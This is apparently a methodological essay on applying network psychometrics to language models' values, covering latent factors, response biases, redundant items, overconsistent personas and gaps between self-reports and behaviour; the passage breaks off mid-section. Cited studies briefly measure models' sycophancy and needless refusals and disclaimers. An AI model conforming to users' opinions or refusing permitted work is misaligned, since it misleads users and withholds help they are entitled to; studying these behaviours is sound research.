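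A nonsignificant result is weak evidence that the networks match. With 20 values and 200 rows in each of two separate data sets, two small estimates of the same edge must differ by about 0.21 for the difference to be significant, even without correcting for the number of edges. Fried and colleagues point out that earlier simulations of the test's power used continuous, independent data. Ratings on a short scale from repeated contexts are neither, so a simulation designed for the study would be a better guide to the test's power.

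The researcher can also choose the important edges in advance. In *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"*, Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022) describe the available methods as mainly exploratory and call the lack of confirmatory ones a serious concern. A developer might preregister five edges by publishing a list of them, with their expected signs and minimum sizes, before collecting new data.

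A short list makes the tests considerably more powerful. To keep the overall risk of a false finding at 5% with 200 contexts, an estimated edge has to exceed about 0.27 if the researcher tests all 190 edges, but only about 0.19 for five. The chance of detecting a true edge of 0.20 rises from 17% to 55%. That is still low, so even a short list needs more than 200 contexts.

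## Could one hidden cause produce the whole network?

An edge can appear in every new sample without being a link between two values. A language model's scores for honesty, caution and loyalty might rise and fall together because each affects the others, or because something unmeasured affects all three. That hidden cause could be a real disposition, such as a general tendency to behave well, or a response style, such as agreeing with every statement whatever its content.

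### How a hidden cause creates edges

Psychologists usually call a latent variable inferred from correlations a factor, and they call a value's correlation with the factor its loading. Suppose several values each load 0.7 on one factor and none of them affects any other. Any two of them then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If researchers could hold the factor constant, these correlations would vanish and the network would have no edges. But they can only hold the other values constant, and each of those measures the factor imperfectly, so some of the factor's influence remains and shows up as edges.

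To find out how much remains, one inverts a correlation matrix with 1 on the diagonal and $r$ everywhere else. For $p$ values, the entries of the inverse are:

$$\kappa_{ii}=\frac{1+(p-2)r}{(1-r)(1+(p-1)r)},\qquad \kappa_{ij}=\frac{-r}{(1-r)(1+(p-1)r)}$$

Dividing the second by the first and reversing the sign gives the formula from the imagination example, here with $r$ at 0.49:

$$\frac{0.49}{1+(p-2)\times0.49}$$

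| Values in the network | Edges | Weight of each edge |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.05 |

The edges get weaker as the network grows because 18 other values together measure the factor better than one does. The edges never reach zero, so the true network always has an edge between every pair of values.

The estimated network may look quite different. Take four values that all correlate at exactly 0.49 in a sample of 100 rows. The complete network has six edges of 0.25. The usual EBICglasso setting adds a penalty of 7.4 points per edge, so removing two edges lowers the penalty by 14.8. If those two edges have no node in common, removing them worsens the fit by only 10.6 points, so the criterion selects the smaller network. (This calculation ignores the lasso's shrinkage.) The remaining four edges form a ring, in which honesty might be connected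 to transparency and caution but not to accountability. These edges grow to 0.36 because they now account for most of the correlation that six edges shared.

The missing edge between honesty and accountability in this ring doesn't reflect anything particular about those two values. Four values can form three different rings, all of which fit these correlations equally well, so which one appeared in a real sample would depend on chance. In this example, the criterion selects the complete network once there are about 150 rows. With ten values, the edges are so weak that the criterion favours removing at least one edge until there are about 1,200 rows.

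### What centrality measures when there is a factor

If the loadings differ, so do the edges. Here are the expected strengths for five invented values that have one common cause and no effect on one another:

| Value | Loading | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 0.9 | 1.25 |
| Honesty | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| Accountability | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| Caution | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| Loyalty | 0.5 | 0.41 |

The two columns rank the values identically. Transparency influences nothing, even though it looks like the hub of the network. Noisy questions lower a loading, so Transparency may have the highest loading only because the researcher wrote better questions about it.

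Hallquist, Wright and Molenaar (2019) made this criticism of symptom networks in *Problems with Centrality Measures in Psychopathology Symptom Networks*. They simulated data from models with latent variables and found that a symptom's strength was redundant with its factor loading in several cases. Closeness and betweenness were sensitive to spurious correlations between symptoms in different clusters, which can make a symptom look like a bridge between two disorders. When a symptom had several latent causes, its centrality mixed them together and was hard to interpret. Hallquist and colleagues recommend looking for evidence of latent variables before interpreting individual symptoms. For a network of a model's values, a researcher could start by comparing the strengths with the loadings from a one-factor model. If the rankings are nearly the same, centrality adds very little to what the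 loadings already show.

### Why a good fit doesn't settle the matter

The invented correlations are 0.70 between honesty and transparency, 0.60 between transparency and accountability, and 0.42 between honesty and accountability. A network with two edges fits them perfectly. So does a single factor with loadings of 0.70 for honesty, 1.00 for transparency and 0.60 for accountability, because multiplying the loadings in pairs gives the same three correlations. The loading of 1.00 means that transparency measures the hidden cause perfectly. More data would not distinguish the two models, since both predict the same correlations.

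Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics*, prove a more general result for yes-or-no answers. They start with the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. Each answer $x_i$ is +1 or −1 and has its own tendency $\mu_i$ towards +1. In the simplest version, every pair of answers is connected with the same strength, $\sigma$. The probability of a set of answers is then proportional to:

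$$\exp\Big(\sum_i \mu_i x_i+\sigma x_+^2\Big)$$

Here $x_+$ is the sum of the answers. The squared term connects them, because squaring a sum multiplies each answer by every other. But an old identity replaces the exponential of a square with an integral over a new variable, $\theta$:

$$\exp(\sigma x_+^2)=\int\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\exp\big(2\sqrt{\sigma}\,x_+\theta-\theta^2\big)\,d\theta$$

Inside the integral, $x_+$ is no longer squared, so for any fixed $\theta$ the expression splits into a separate term for each answer. The answers are then independent given $\theta$, so $\theta$ acts as a latent variable. The result is a version of the Rasch model, a standard model in educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the student's ability and the difficulty of the question. A network with no hidden cause therefore gives the same probabilities as a test of one hidden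 ability, provided the ability has a slightly unusual distribution, which is close to normal when the connections are weak.

Marsman and colleagues extend this to Ising networks with any pattern of connections, which may need several latent variables instead of one. They also show that different sets of loadings can correspond to the same network, so even someone who prefers the latent variables can't always identify them.

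Still, one factor can't explain every network. If a single factor produces the correlations among four values, then splitting the values into two pairs and multiplying the two pairs' correlations gives the same result however the values are split. Suppose four values form a chain in which neighbours correlate at 0.7. Pairing the first value with the second and the third with the fourth gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, while the other two pairings each give 0.24, so one factor can't be the explanation. A researcher can therefore reject a particular factor model, but can't use the correlations to rule out that some more complicated set of hidden causes produced them.

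In practice the choice is even harder because samples are noisy. Van Bork and colleagues, writing about general factors in intelligence, personality and psychopathology, warn that researchers often compare models that are almost indistinguishable statistically but have radically different meanings. Small chance differences between samples can then lead to very different theories.

Correlations can also have a third source. Marsman and colleagues point out that two unrelated variables become correlated if a researcher selects cases by something that both affect. For example, a developer might analyse only answers that passed a quality filter, which accepts an answer if it is either very honest or very cautious. Among the accepted answers, the less honest ones will tend to be more cautious, so the network will have a negative edge between honesty and caution even if neither influences the other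 and they share no hidden cause.

Advocates of networks can use this equivalence to argue against factors. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) argues that a factor model may fit well because the data come from a network of interacting parts, in which case the latent variable is a "convenient fiction". It can still be useful for calculation. For example, training a language model for honesty might also increase its transparency, and training it for transparency might increase its accountability. A factor analysis could then find a "general integrity" factor that only summarizes these effects. This is a fair reply, but by the same reasoning, a network model's good fit doesn't show that its edges exist. Interventions may help. *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* (Romeijn and Williamson, 2018) argues this for latent variable models whose parameters can't be settled by the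 data alone.

### Evidence of shared causes in language models

There is some evidence of a shared cause in language models. Across 45 questionnaires, Plisiecki and colleagues found one shared dimension that accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models, while the next largest accounted for 12.0%. If the questionnaires had been unrelated, the largest dimension would have accounted for about 8% by chance.

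The 47.1% refers to summary scores, one per questionnaire, rather than individual answers. Each score is a weighted sum of the questionnaire's answers that mostly reflects its leading dimension and leaves out the others. Using these scores probably makes the questionnaires look more alike than treating every answer separately would. Even so, 32 of the 45 scores correlated with the shared dimension at more than 0.5 in absolute value, including those from questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness and the need for definite answers. The models answered each question in a separate request, so they couldn't have adjusted their answers to match earlier ones.

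Plisiecki and colleagues call this the Pinocchio dimension, because models at one end are more willing to claim inner experiences. They tested that interpretation in two ways. First, they asked the models to answer as a typical human. If the models had disagreed about whether to claim experiences of their own, this instruction should make them disagree less on such questions. They scored each model based on the questions where disagreement did shrink, and these scores correlated at 0.86 with the shared dimension.

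Second, three psychology students rated 300 of the questionnaire items without seeing the models' answers. Models high on the dimension agreed more with items about inner life and less with socially desirable ones, and desirability had the larger effect (−0.41, versus 0.23 for inner life, in standardised units). Together, six rated properties explained 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to the dimension, and some of the remaining variation must be noise.

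A dimension that accounts for 47.1% of the variance has a typical loading of about 0.69, almost the same as in the invented example. If the questionnaires had nothing else in common, a network of the 45 scores would have 990 edges of about 0.02, far too weak to detect with 50 models.

For values, the case for a single cause is weaker. When Plisiecki and colleagues analysed each questionnaire separately, they kept one factor for a scale of depression, anxiety and stress, two for a moral foundations questionnaire and three for a questionnaire on Schwartz's values. Values may therefore have more structure than reports of distress do, but these numbers are rough because only about 35 models had answered every item of the two values questionnaires.

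In *Personality Without Persons*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested many more models, 244 from 49 families. They adapted a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) for language models. Four of the five scales merged into one, with correlations of 0.92 or more. Comparisons between base models and versions trained to follow instructions suggested that this training shifts scores towards socially desirable traits, so the training is a plausible common cause.

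A partial correlation network would hide this problem. If four scales all correlate at 0.92, each partial correlation is 0.92 / (1 + 2 × 0.92), or 0.32. The diagram would show four separate traits with moderately strong edges between them, about as strong as the edge between security and adventure in Stanciu's human network, even though the four scales were nearly interchangeable. A researcher should therefore look at the ordinary correlations first and combine any scales that are almost duplicates.

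Zierahn and colleagues also found that differences between models made up only 3% of the total variance in scores. This is compatible with the 47.1%, which is a share of those differences, whatever their size. But if the differences are small, a minor response style could easily account for most of them.

*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, by Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, provides good evidence of such a style. They gave 56 models a personality questionnaire in which about half the items are reverse-worded. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is an ordinary item and "I keep my cool" is a reversed one. People who agree with ordinary items tend to disagree with reversed ones, and the correlations between their average answers to the two kinds ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits. Among the language models, the correlations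 were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81, so models that agreed more with statements of one kind also agreed more with their opposites. Meyer and colleagues calculate that this bias accounts for 81–90% of the differences between models, compared with 9–16% of those between people.

Suppose that honesty and caution are unrelated, and that a bias affecting both equally accounts for 85% of the variance in answers. If all the items are worded in the same direction, the two scores will correlate at 0.85. If 30% of the items on each scale are reversed, the correlation falls to 0.48, and if half are reversed, it is zero. If every honesty item is worded positively and every caution item negatively, it is −0.85. The researcher's choice of wording could determine both the size and the sign of the edge between the two traits.

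More capable models have less of this bias, but they still have some. On a scale that combined personality and risk-taking, the bias averaged 0.23 for ten proprietary models and 0.48 for open ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person. Meyer and colleagues did not measure the bias on values questionnaires, where it could be larger or smaller.

All these results concern differences between models. An older study suggests that a single model's answers need not have a common cause. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, collected about 400 runs from each of three GPT models at varying temperatures. GPT-4 Turbo's answers varied too little to analyse. Within both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, answers to different questions on a dark personality questionnaire had too little in common to justify looking for any factor. On a broader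 personality questionnaire, the factors in these two models' answers did not match the six intended traits. This is weak evidence about current models, because the models tested are out of date and repeated runs are poor rows of data for the reasons given earlier. But it is a reason not to assume that a factor found across models also operates within each one.

If each row is a context for the same model, a response style that never changes adds the same amount to every row, so it can't create an edge. But the context itself can be a common cause. A more serious situation might make a model more honest, more cautious and more transparent at once, just as the instructions about vividness changed every rating in the imagination study.

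### Removing the shared dimension

The most obvious remedy is to estimate the largest shared dimension, subtract it from every score, and draw a network of what remains. This can produce oppositions that were never in the data. Consider ten values in two groups of five, with correlations of 0.60 within each group and 0.30 between them. Every edge in the true network is positive, though those between the groups are only about 0.02. The first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores with the largest variance, is simply their average in this case. Subtracting it has the following effect:

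| Pair | Correlation before | Covariance left over | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same group | 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.49 = 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Different groups | 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.49 = −0.19 | −0.37 |

(The component accounts for 49% of each score's variance, which leaves 0.51 to divide by.)

Removing the component subtracts the average agreement from every pair, so the correlation becomes negative for any pair that agreed less than average. Values from different groups rose together before this step, but afterwards one seems to fall when the other rises. These negative correlations are the largest left, so a penalised network would keep them first.

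When the first component is the average of the scores, subtracting it centres each row and has the side effects described earlier. For example, suppose one factor makes ten values all correlate with each other at 0.49. Removing that factor would leave correlations of zero, but removing the first component leaves correlations of −0.11 and a matrix with no inverse.

Measuring the shared dimension with separate questions is safer. A researcher could use a questionnaire on unrelated subjects to estimate how readily a model agrees with statements, then control for that estimate. This avoids the artificial negative correlations, but it controls only for what the extra questions measure, and measurement error will leave some of the bias.

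### Modelling the response style

Reverse-worded items provide another estimate of the bias. In the model that Meyer and colleagues use, an answer to an ordinary item is the trait plus the bias, and an answer to a reversed item is the mirror image of the trait plus the same bias. If $\bar{R}_f$ and $\bar{R}_r$ are the average answers to ordinary and reversed items, and $m$ is the midpoint of the scale:

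$$\text{trait}=m+\frac{\bar{R}_f-\bar{R}_r}{2},\qquad \text{bias}=\frac{\bar{R}_f+\bar{R}_r}{2}-m$$

Suppose a model averages 4.5 out of 5 on statements that describe honesty and 3.5 on statements that describe dishonesty. A researcher who used only the first kind would consider the model very honest. The formulas give a trait score of 3.5, just above the midpoint of 3, and a bias of 1. The trait scores can then serve as the network's nodes.

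This works only if the bias is the same for both kinds of item. It also doesn't correct for other response styles, such as preferring the ends or the middle of the scale. Most importantly, it doesn't remove social desirability. A model that always chooses the admirable answer will agree that it is honest and disagree that it lies, as an honest model would. Meyer and colleagues note that the formulas count this as part of the trait. Desirability could still connect every virtue in the network, even with perfectly balanced questions.

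Forced choices may help with that. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) uses pairs of statements matched for desirability, so that neither option is obviously more admirable. But the scores must come from a suitable statistical model. Otherwise they will be ipsative, meaning that a higher score on one trait forces lower scores on others, and the network will contain artificial negative edges.

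Correcting the ratings for a shared cause could also remove too much. If training gives a model a general disposition to behave well, which makes it both honest and cautious, the developer wants to know about that disposition too. But it could look the same statistically as a habit of choosing admirable answers. Comparing the ratings with the model's behavior in realistic tasks would be more informative than any correction to the ratings alone.

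### Combining factors and networks

In *Generalized Network Psychometrics*, Epskamp and colleagues describe two ways to combine a network model with a factor model.

In a latent network model, each node is a latent variable that several questions measure. A researcher might ask five questions about honesty and five about caution, estimate one factor for each value, and draw edges between the factors. Random error in a single question then distorts the network much less. Epskamp and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with four latent variables in a chain and three questions for each. The method rarely added false edges, and it found the true ones well with 500 rows or more. But a response style that affects all the questions will also connect the latent variables, so this model doesn't solve the problem of a cause common to the whole network.

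A residual network model addresses that problem by attributing part of the correlation to one or more factors and representing the rest as a network. One example in the paper is a health questionnaire that asks whether people can walk a few hundred metres and whether they can walk more than a kilometre. Anyone who can do the second can do the first, so the two answers will be related even among people in equally good health. Questions about values can overlap similarly, including in their wording.

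An invented example shows the difference from an ordinary network. Honesty, transparency, accountability and caution all load 0.7 on one factor, and honesty and transparency also have a specific link of 0.40:

| Pair | Ordinary network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty and transparency | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Accountability and caution | 0.29 | 0 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 0.17 | 0 |

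The ordinary network has six edges, five of which exist only because of the factor. The residual network shows just the specific link.

With only four values, another residual network fits the same correlations equally well. In that network, honesty and transparency load 0.83 on the factor and have no link between them, while accountability and caution load 0.59 and have a link of 0.22. A fifth value that loads on the factor but has no residual links would show which network is right. A residual network needs many missing edges, because a factor combined with a complete network can fit any set of correlations.

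The researcher also has to decide how much the factor may explain. A residual network model attributes any correlation that all the values share to the factor. If ten values reinforced one another equally, the model would attribute all their correlation to the factor and leave the network empty. So the model can identify links that the shared correlation doesn't explain, but it can't show whether the shared correlation comes from a hidden cause.

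Sample size is another constraint. In simulations with two factors and five questions per factor, Epskamp and colleagues conclude that the method finds true edges well with more than 250 rows. The 244 models in *Personality Without Persons* fall just short, and many of them belong to the same families. It would be more realistic to test one model in several hundred contexts and treat each context as a row.

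### Testing whether one cause is enough

A researcher with several hundred contexts could also test the single-cause explanation by comparing topics. If a topic affects a model's values only through one factor, it must move each value in proportion to that value's loading. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor* turns this into a formal test. For values $i$ and $j$ with loadings $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$, and for any change of topic:

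$$\lambda_i\times(\text{shift in } j)=\lambda_j\times(\text{shift in } i)$$

With at least three topics, the researcher doesn't need to know the loadings, because the ratio of the two shifts must be the same for every change of topic. Suppose moving from cooking questions to medical ones raises a model's average honesty score by 0.4 and its caution score by 0.2. If moving from cooking to legal questions raises honesty by 0.6, it should raise caution by 0.3. If caution rises by 0.9 instead, and the difference is too large to be chance, topics can't be affecting the two values through one factor alone.

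A rejection wouldn't prove that honesty and caution influence each other, since legal questions might call for caution directly or there might be two hidden causes. A pass also wouldn't prove that there is only one cause, because two causes could happen to produce proportional shifts across the topics studied. Using a dozen varied topics instead of three would make that coincidence less likely.

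## Does the network describe the model or what it knows about people?

An edge may also appear because two questions mean nearly the same thing, so any consistent respondent would answer them alike. Or the model may have learned from text that honest people tend to be cautious, and its answers may reproduce that pattern. Either source can produce a stable and plausible network, even if the edges have little to do with how the model makes its own judgments.

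### Nodes that measure the same thing

Psychologists call the first problem node redundancy. *Exploratory Graph Analysis of the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire* gives the example of "I like attending social events" and "I like going to parties". Both answers depend on how much someone likes parties, which is narrower than extraversion, the trait the items are supposed to measure. Such items can form a small community of their own in some samples but not others, so exploratory graph analysis may find too many dimensions.

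Redundancy also distorts edges and centrality. Suppose a network has one honesty item and one caution item, which correlate at 0.50. A researcher then adds a second honesty item that correlates at 0.90 with the first and at 0.50 with caution:

| | One honesty item | Two honesty items |
|---|---|---|
| Edge between honesty and caution | 0.50 | 0.13 for each honesty item |
| Edge between the two honesty items | – | 0.87 |
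| Strength of an honesty item | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Strength of caution | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The new item adds almost no information, yet honesty now looks much more central than caution, and the link between them has nearly disappeared. *Symptom networks of therapy-seeking individuals with comorbid psychosis and PTSD* warns that redundant items tend to have high strength because they overlap, so researchers can overestimate their importance.

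There are several ways to find redundant items. *Development and Validation of a New Measure of Work Annoyance* describes four, the simplest of which is to look for correlations above 0.71, where two items share half their variance. Another, unique variable analysis, checks whether two nodes have similar connections to the rest of the network. It calculates their weighted topological overlap:

$$\omega_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}+\sum_{u}w_{iu}w_{uj}}{\min(k_i,k_j)+1-|w_{ij}|}$$

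Here $w$ is an edge weight, $k$ is a node's strength, and the sum runs over all the other nodes. In the example, the overlap is 0.78 for the two honesty items and 0.22 for an honesty item and caution. *Measuring the influence of beliefs in belief networks* (2021) uses a cutoff of 0.25 for redundancy. *The Longitudinal Interplay Between Loneliness and Depressive Symptoms During Late Childhood* uses the same cutoff, but counts a pair as redundant only if its overlap exceeds 0.25 on two separate occasions and the items are also similar in meaning.

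Checking what the questions mean is especially important with language models. A high overlap between two questions could mean that they are nearly the same or that the model closely links two different values. To tell which, a researcher needs a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on the model's answers. One option is to compare the questions' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text and are similar for texts with related meanings.

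Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, used embeddings to match questionnaire items with definitions of Schwartz's values and the Big Five traits. The closest definition was the right one for 77–81% of the items, depending on the questionnaire. An item about having "a forgiving nature", for example, is obviously about agreeableness. So the communities in a network of such items could match the textbook values and traits simply because the model answers similar sentences similarly.

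### How much models know about people

Embeddings can also predict how human values relate to one another. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings of the items in a questionnaire on Schwartz's values. After further processing, the embeddings explained 55% of the variance in how similar the value dimensions are in human data. The processing was needed partly because earlier methods had trouble producing negative correlations. Opposites such as safety and adventure often appear in similar sentences, so their embeddings can be close even though people who want one tend not to want the other.

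In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave several models the Big Five answers of 816 people and asked the models to answer nine other psychological scales as each person. The correlations between scales in the generated answers closely matched those in the human data (R² above 0.88). The models did much better than a prediction from semantic similarity, and nearly as well as algorithms trained on the same data set. Their reasoning showed that they first turned the scores into a short description of the person, then answered from it.

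Some of the structure came from the people's Big Five scores, which were already correlated. But a model still needed information about how those traits relate to the other nine scales, and semantic similarity alone didn't provide it.

Models can also predict such correlations directly. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* (Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared people with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and PersonalityMap, a neural network built for the task. All the AI systems beat the vast majority of laypeople and academic experts. But when the study used each group's median prediction, the experts and PersonalityMap beat the two general models on most measures. Both general models are now more than two years old, so current ones probably predict these correlations at least as well.

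A model therefore has enough knowledge to produce a human-like network even if its own judgments have a different structure. None of these studies shows that a model uses this knowledge when it answers for itself, but a questionnaire makes it easy to do so. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four common questionnaires about values, personality, moral foundations and dark traits:

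| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in the missing keyword of an item | 41% correct | 79% correct |
| Naming the trait or value an item measures (1 = perfect) | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Giving the official score for each possible answer (average error) | 0.33 points | 0.02 points |
| Choosing answers that produce a requested score (average error) | 0.44 points | 0.11 points |

Han and colleagues call this contamination, meaning that the test material was in the models' training data. The missing keywords are fairly good evidence of that, although a model could guess some of them. The 0.95 figure is less convincing, because an item's wording often reveals what it measures. A model that can produce a requested score also doesn't necessarily adjust its answers toward a particular score when nobody asks.

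Memorised wording may not be the main problem. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compared 37 models' answers with those of 263 Lithuanian employees. The models recalled at most 4.7% of the items word for word, and recall was unrelated to how closely a model reproduced the human data. New questions would prevent memorisation, but if a question were obviously about honesty, the model could still answer it using what it has learned about honest people.

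### Personas that are too consistent

Models tend to exaggerate the correlations found in people, so a network of personas may not look like a network of people. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to American surveys. The simulated opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as people's. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in the simulated opinions as in people's. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three models, exaggerated the most, although it answered all the questions at once, which may have made it more consistent.

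Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found something similar in Europe. They built 14,000 personas from real respondents in 28 countries, including their personal values, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as each one. To measure how many independent patterns the answers contained, they used the participation ratio. With $\lambda$ for the variance of each principal component, $p$ for the number of questions and $\overline{r^2}$ for the average squared correlation between two questions, the ratio for a correlation matrix is:

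$$\frac{\left(\sum\lambda\right)^2}{\sum\lambda^2}=\frac{p}{1+(p-1)\,\overline{r^2}}$$

The ratio is 15 if the 15 questions are unrelated and 1 if they all correlate perfectly. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. If Suchecki and Florès computed it from correlations, a typical correlation between two questions was about 0.20 in people's answers, 0.38 in Gemini's and 0.36 in GPT-5-mini's.

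The persona attribute closest in meaning to a question tended to have the most influence on the model's answer. When Suchecki and Florès removed the most important attribute from the description, the second most important became the most influential for 13 of the 15 questions. The network could therefore have an edge between two values because the model based its answers about both on the same line of the description.

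Raising the temperature doesn't solve this. Bang and colleagues found that higher temperatures, longer life stories and instructions to be less stereotypical weakened the correlations mainly by making the answers more random. The answers of Qwen3.8-27B personas were then only 33–59% as stable as those of people asked again ten days later. Giving each persona lasting personal priorities and specific disagreements with its party worked better. After the researchers adjusted the answers to match human totals within each party, the Qwen personas' answers on unrelated issues in one survey were 1.10 times as correlated as people's and 95% as stable.

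Too much consistency can also create false findings about how variables are connected. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested whether one variable affected another through a third, and the simulated employees showed significant indirect effects on four of seven paths that had none in the human data. In a follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), the models' answers again correlated too strongly across items, but separated the subscales of a questionnaire less well than people's answers did.

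The same blurring affects moral character. Beautiful Minds' *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality* describes a study by Nuermaimaiti Wubuli and colleagues (2026), who compared 404 people with 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek. The essay's author helped create one of the study's personality scales. People with darker traits gave less weight to moral norms. The models reproduced this pattern, but the dark characters they played gave moral norms almost no weight. Prompts for Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism produced nearly the same responses, even though they explained how the traits differ. A network of these four traits built from the models' responses would mostly describe one stereotype of a bad person.

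These exaggerations are compatible with the R² of 0.88 found by Liu and colleagues. If R² measures how well one set of correlations predicts another, it stays the same when every correlation doubles. But the network can change. Suppose that people's correlations are half those in the first invented example: 0.35 between honesty and transparency, 0.30 between transparency and accountability, and 0.21 between honesty and accountability. The partial correlation between honesty and accountability is then:

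$$\frac{0.21-0.35\times0.30}{\sqrt{(1-0.35^2)(1-0.30^2)}}\approx0.12$$

If a model doubles all three correlations, they become 0.70, 0.60 and 0.42, and this edge disappears. The human and simulated correlations would have an R² of 1, yet the networks would have different edges. A missing or extra edge is therefore weak evidence that a model's values are organised differently from people's, unless the researcher has accounted for exaggerated correlations.

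### Do self-reports and behaviour have the same structure?

A link that comes only from a model's knowledge of questionnaires should be weaker or absent in its behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuned ones had stronger correlations between self-control and the Big Five, mostly in the same direction as in people. But when 12 tuned models did tasks involving risk, bias, honesty and sycophancy (conforming to the user's opinion), only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were significant. Of these, 52% ran in the direction expected from people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling the models to be agreeable raised their self-reported agreeableness but had little consistent effect on sycophancy.

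One objection is that broad traits predict specific actions poorly in people too. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han et al., 2026) therefore asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions for particular tasks. When the questions and the task were in one conversation, the average correlation between the models' answers and their behavior was 0.40 for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, about the same as in people. Big Five scores predicted almost none of the models' behavior.

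When self-reports and behaviour were measured in separate conversations, the correlation between them fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, but from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive relation overall. So a shared conversation can create edges between self-reports and behaviour, as it can between questionnaire answers.

Another objection is that human traits may be the wrong ones for language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about behaviours such as needless refusals and disclaimers. The answers of 25 models formed five factors that replicated well, and 151 people rated examples of the models' behaviour on the same five qualities. On average, self-reports and human ratings correlated at only 0.09. For guardedness, which people rated most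 reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but with 25 models even that could be chance. So self-reports can have a clear and repeatable structure and still be almost unrelated to behaviour.

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead analysed behaviour, using 27,803 records of 80 models carrying out tasks such as programming and research. It found six factors. Two concern what an agent does, namely how much it plans and how much it analyses before acting. The other four concern its language, such as how often it writes "we" and "please".

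The average absolute correlation between these factors and self-reported Big Five traits was 0.11. The paper's p-values imply that this comparison used about 65 models, and with that many, unrelated scores would average about 0.10 by chance. But some of the factors match their traits only loosely. For instance, writing "we" and "please" is a narrow measure of agreeableness.

Most of these results compare scores, and two sets of scores can disagree even if they share the same internal structure. Song and colleagues came closer to comparing structures. They gave eight open models a questionnaire on Schwartz's values, then calculated how likely each model was to produce various responses to realistic requests. Earlier research had linked each response to a value by asking people how well the response matched their own thinking.

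In the questionnaire, the value an item measured explained 53% of the variance in its scores, compared with 23% expected by chance. For the realistic responses, it explained about 4%, the same as chance. The models' rankings of the ten values also differed between the two methods. The average rank correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.74 between two versions of the questionnaire.

Song and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire structure mostly reflects transparent wording. That is plausible, but noise in the behavioural measure could also hide a real structure. As written, their score averages the log-probabilities of whole responses without adjusting for length, so longer responses would tend to score lower. It also gives the same weight to responses that people high in a value endorsed and those they rejected. The analysis tests whether a model gives similar scores to items about the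 same value, so it doesn't show whether two values vary together across contexts.

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, does examine how values vary together in behaviour. Anthropic sampled 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, drawn equally from three models and 20 languages. Claude labelled each of 339 values as present or absent in its responses. Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed, then looked for values that tended to appear together. The result was four axes:

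| Axis | Values at one end | Values at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth or rigor | Encouragement, positive framing | Accuracy, transparency |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance |
| Candor or execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results orientation, optimization |

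Claude tended to show less rigor in conversations where it showed more warmth, although both could appear together. Honesty and caution, the pair from the earlier developer examples, mainly define different axes. Differences between the three models were small compared with differences between conversations, so the axes mostly describe how Claude's responses vary across conversations.

The four axes capture only 15% of the variation, though that is far more than the roughly 1% expected if the labels were unrelated and equally variable. The axes are also not partial correlations, so the study doesn't show whether an edge would connect warmth and accuracy with the other values held constant.

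Moving from self-reports to behaviour doesn't fully remove the problem of meaning either. The cautious end of the first axis includes "responsible communication", "responsibility" and "responsible guidance". If Claude, as the labeller, marks all three whenever it sees one, they will vary together because their names are similar. A behavioural network therefore needs a check for redundant labels, just as a questionnaire needs one for redundant items.

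### A baseline for the edges

One way to find the informative edges is to predict the network without using the model's answers. The researcher needs two figures for each pair of values: the similarity of their items' embeddings, $s_{ij}$, and the human partial correlation for the same items, $h_{ij}$. A regression then predicts the edge weights in the model's network:

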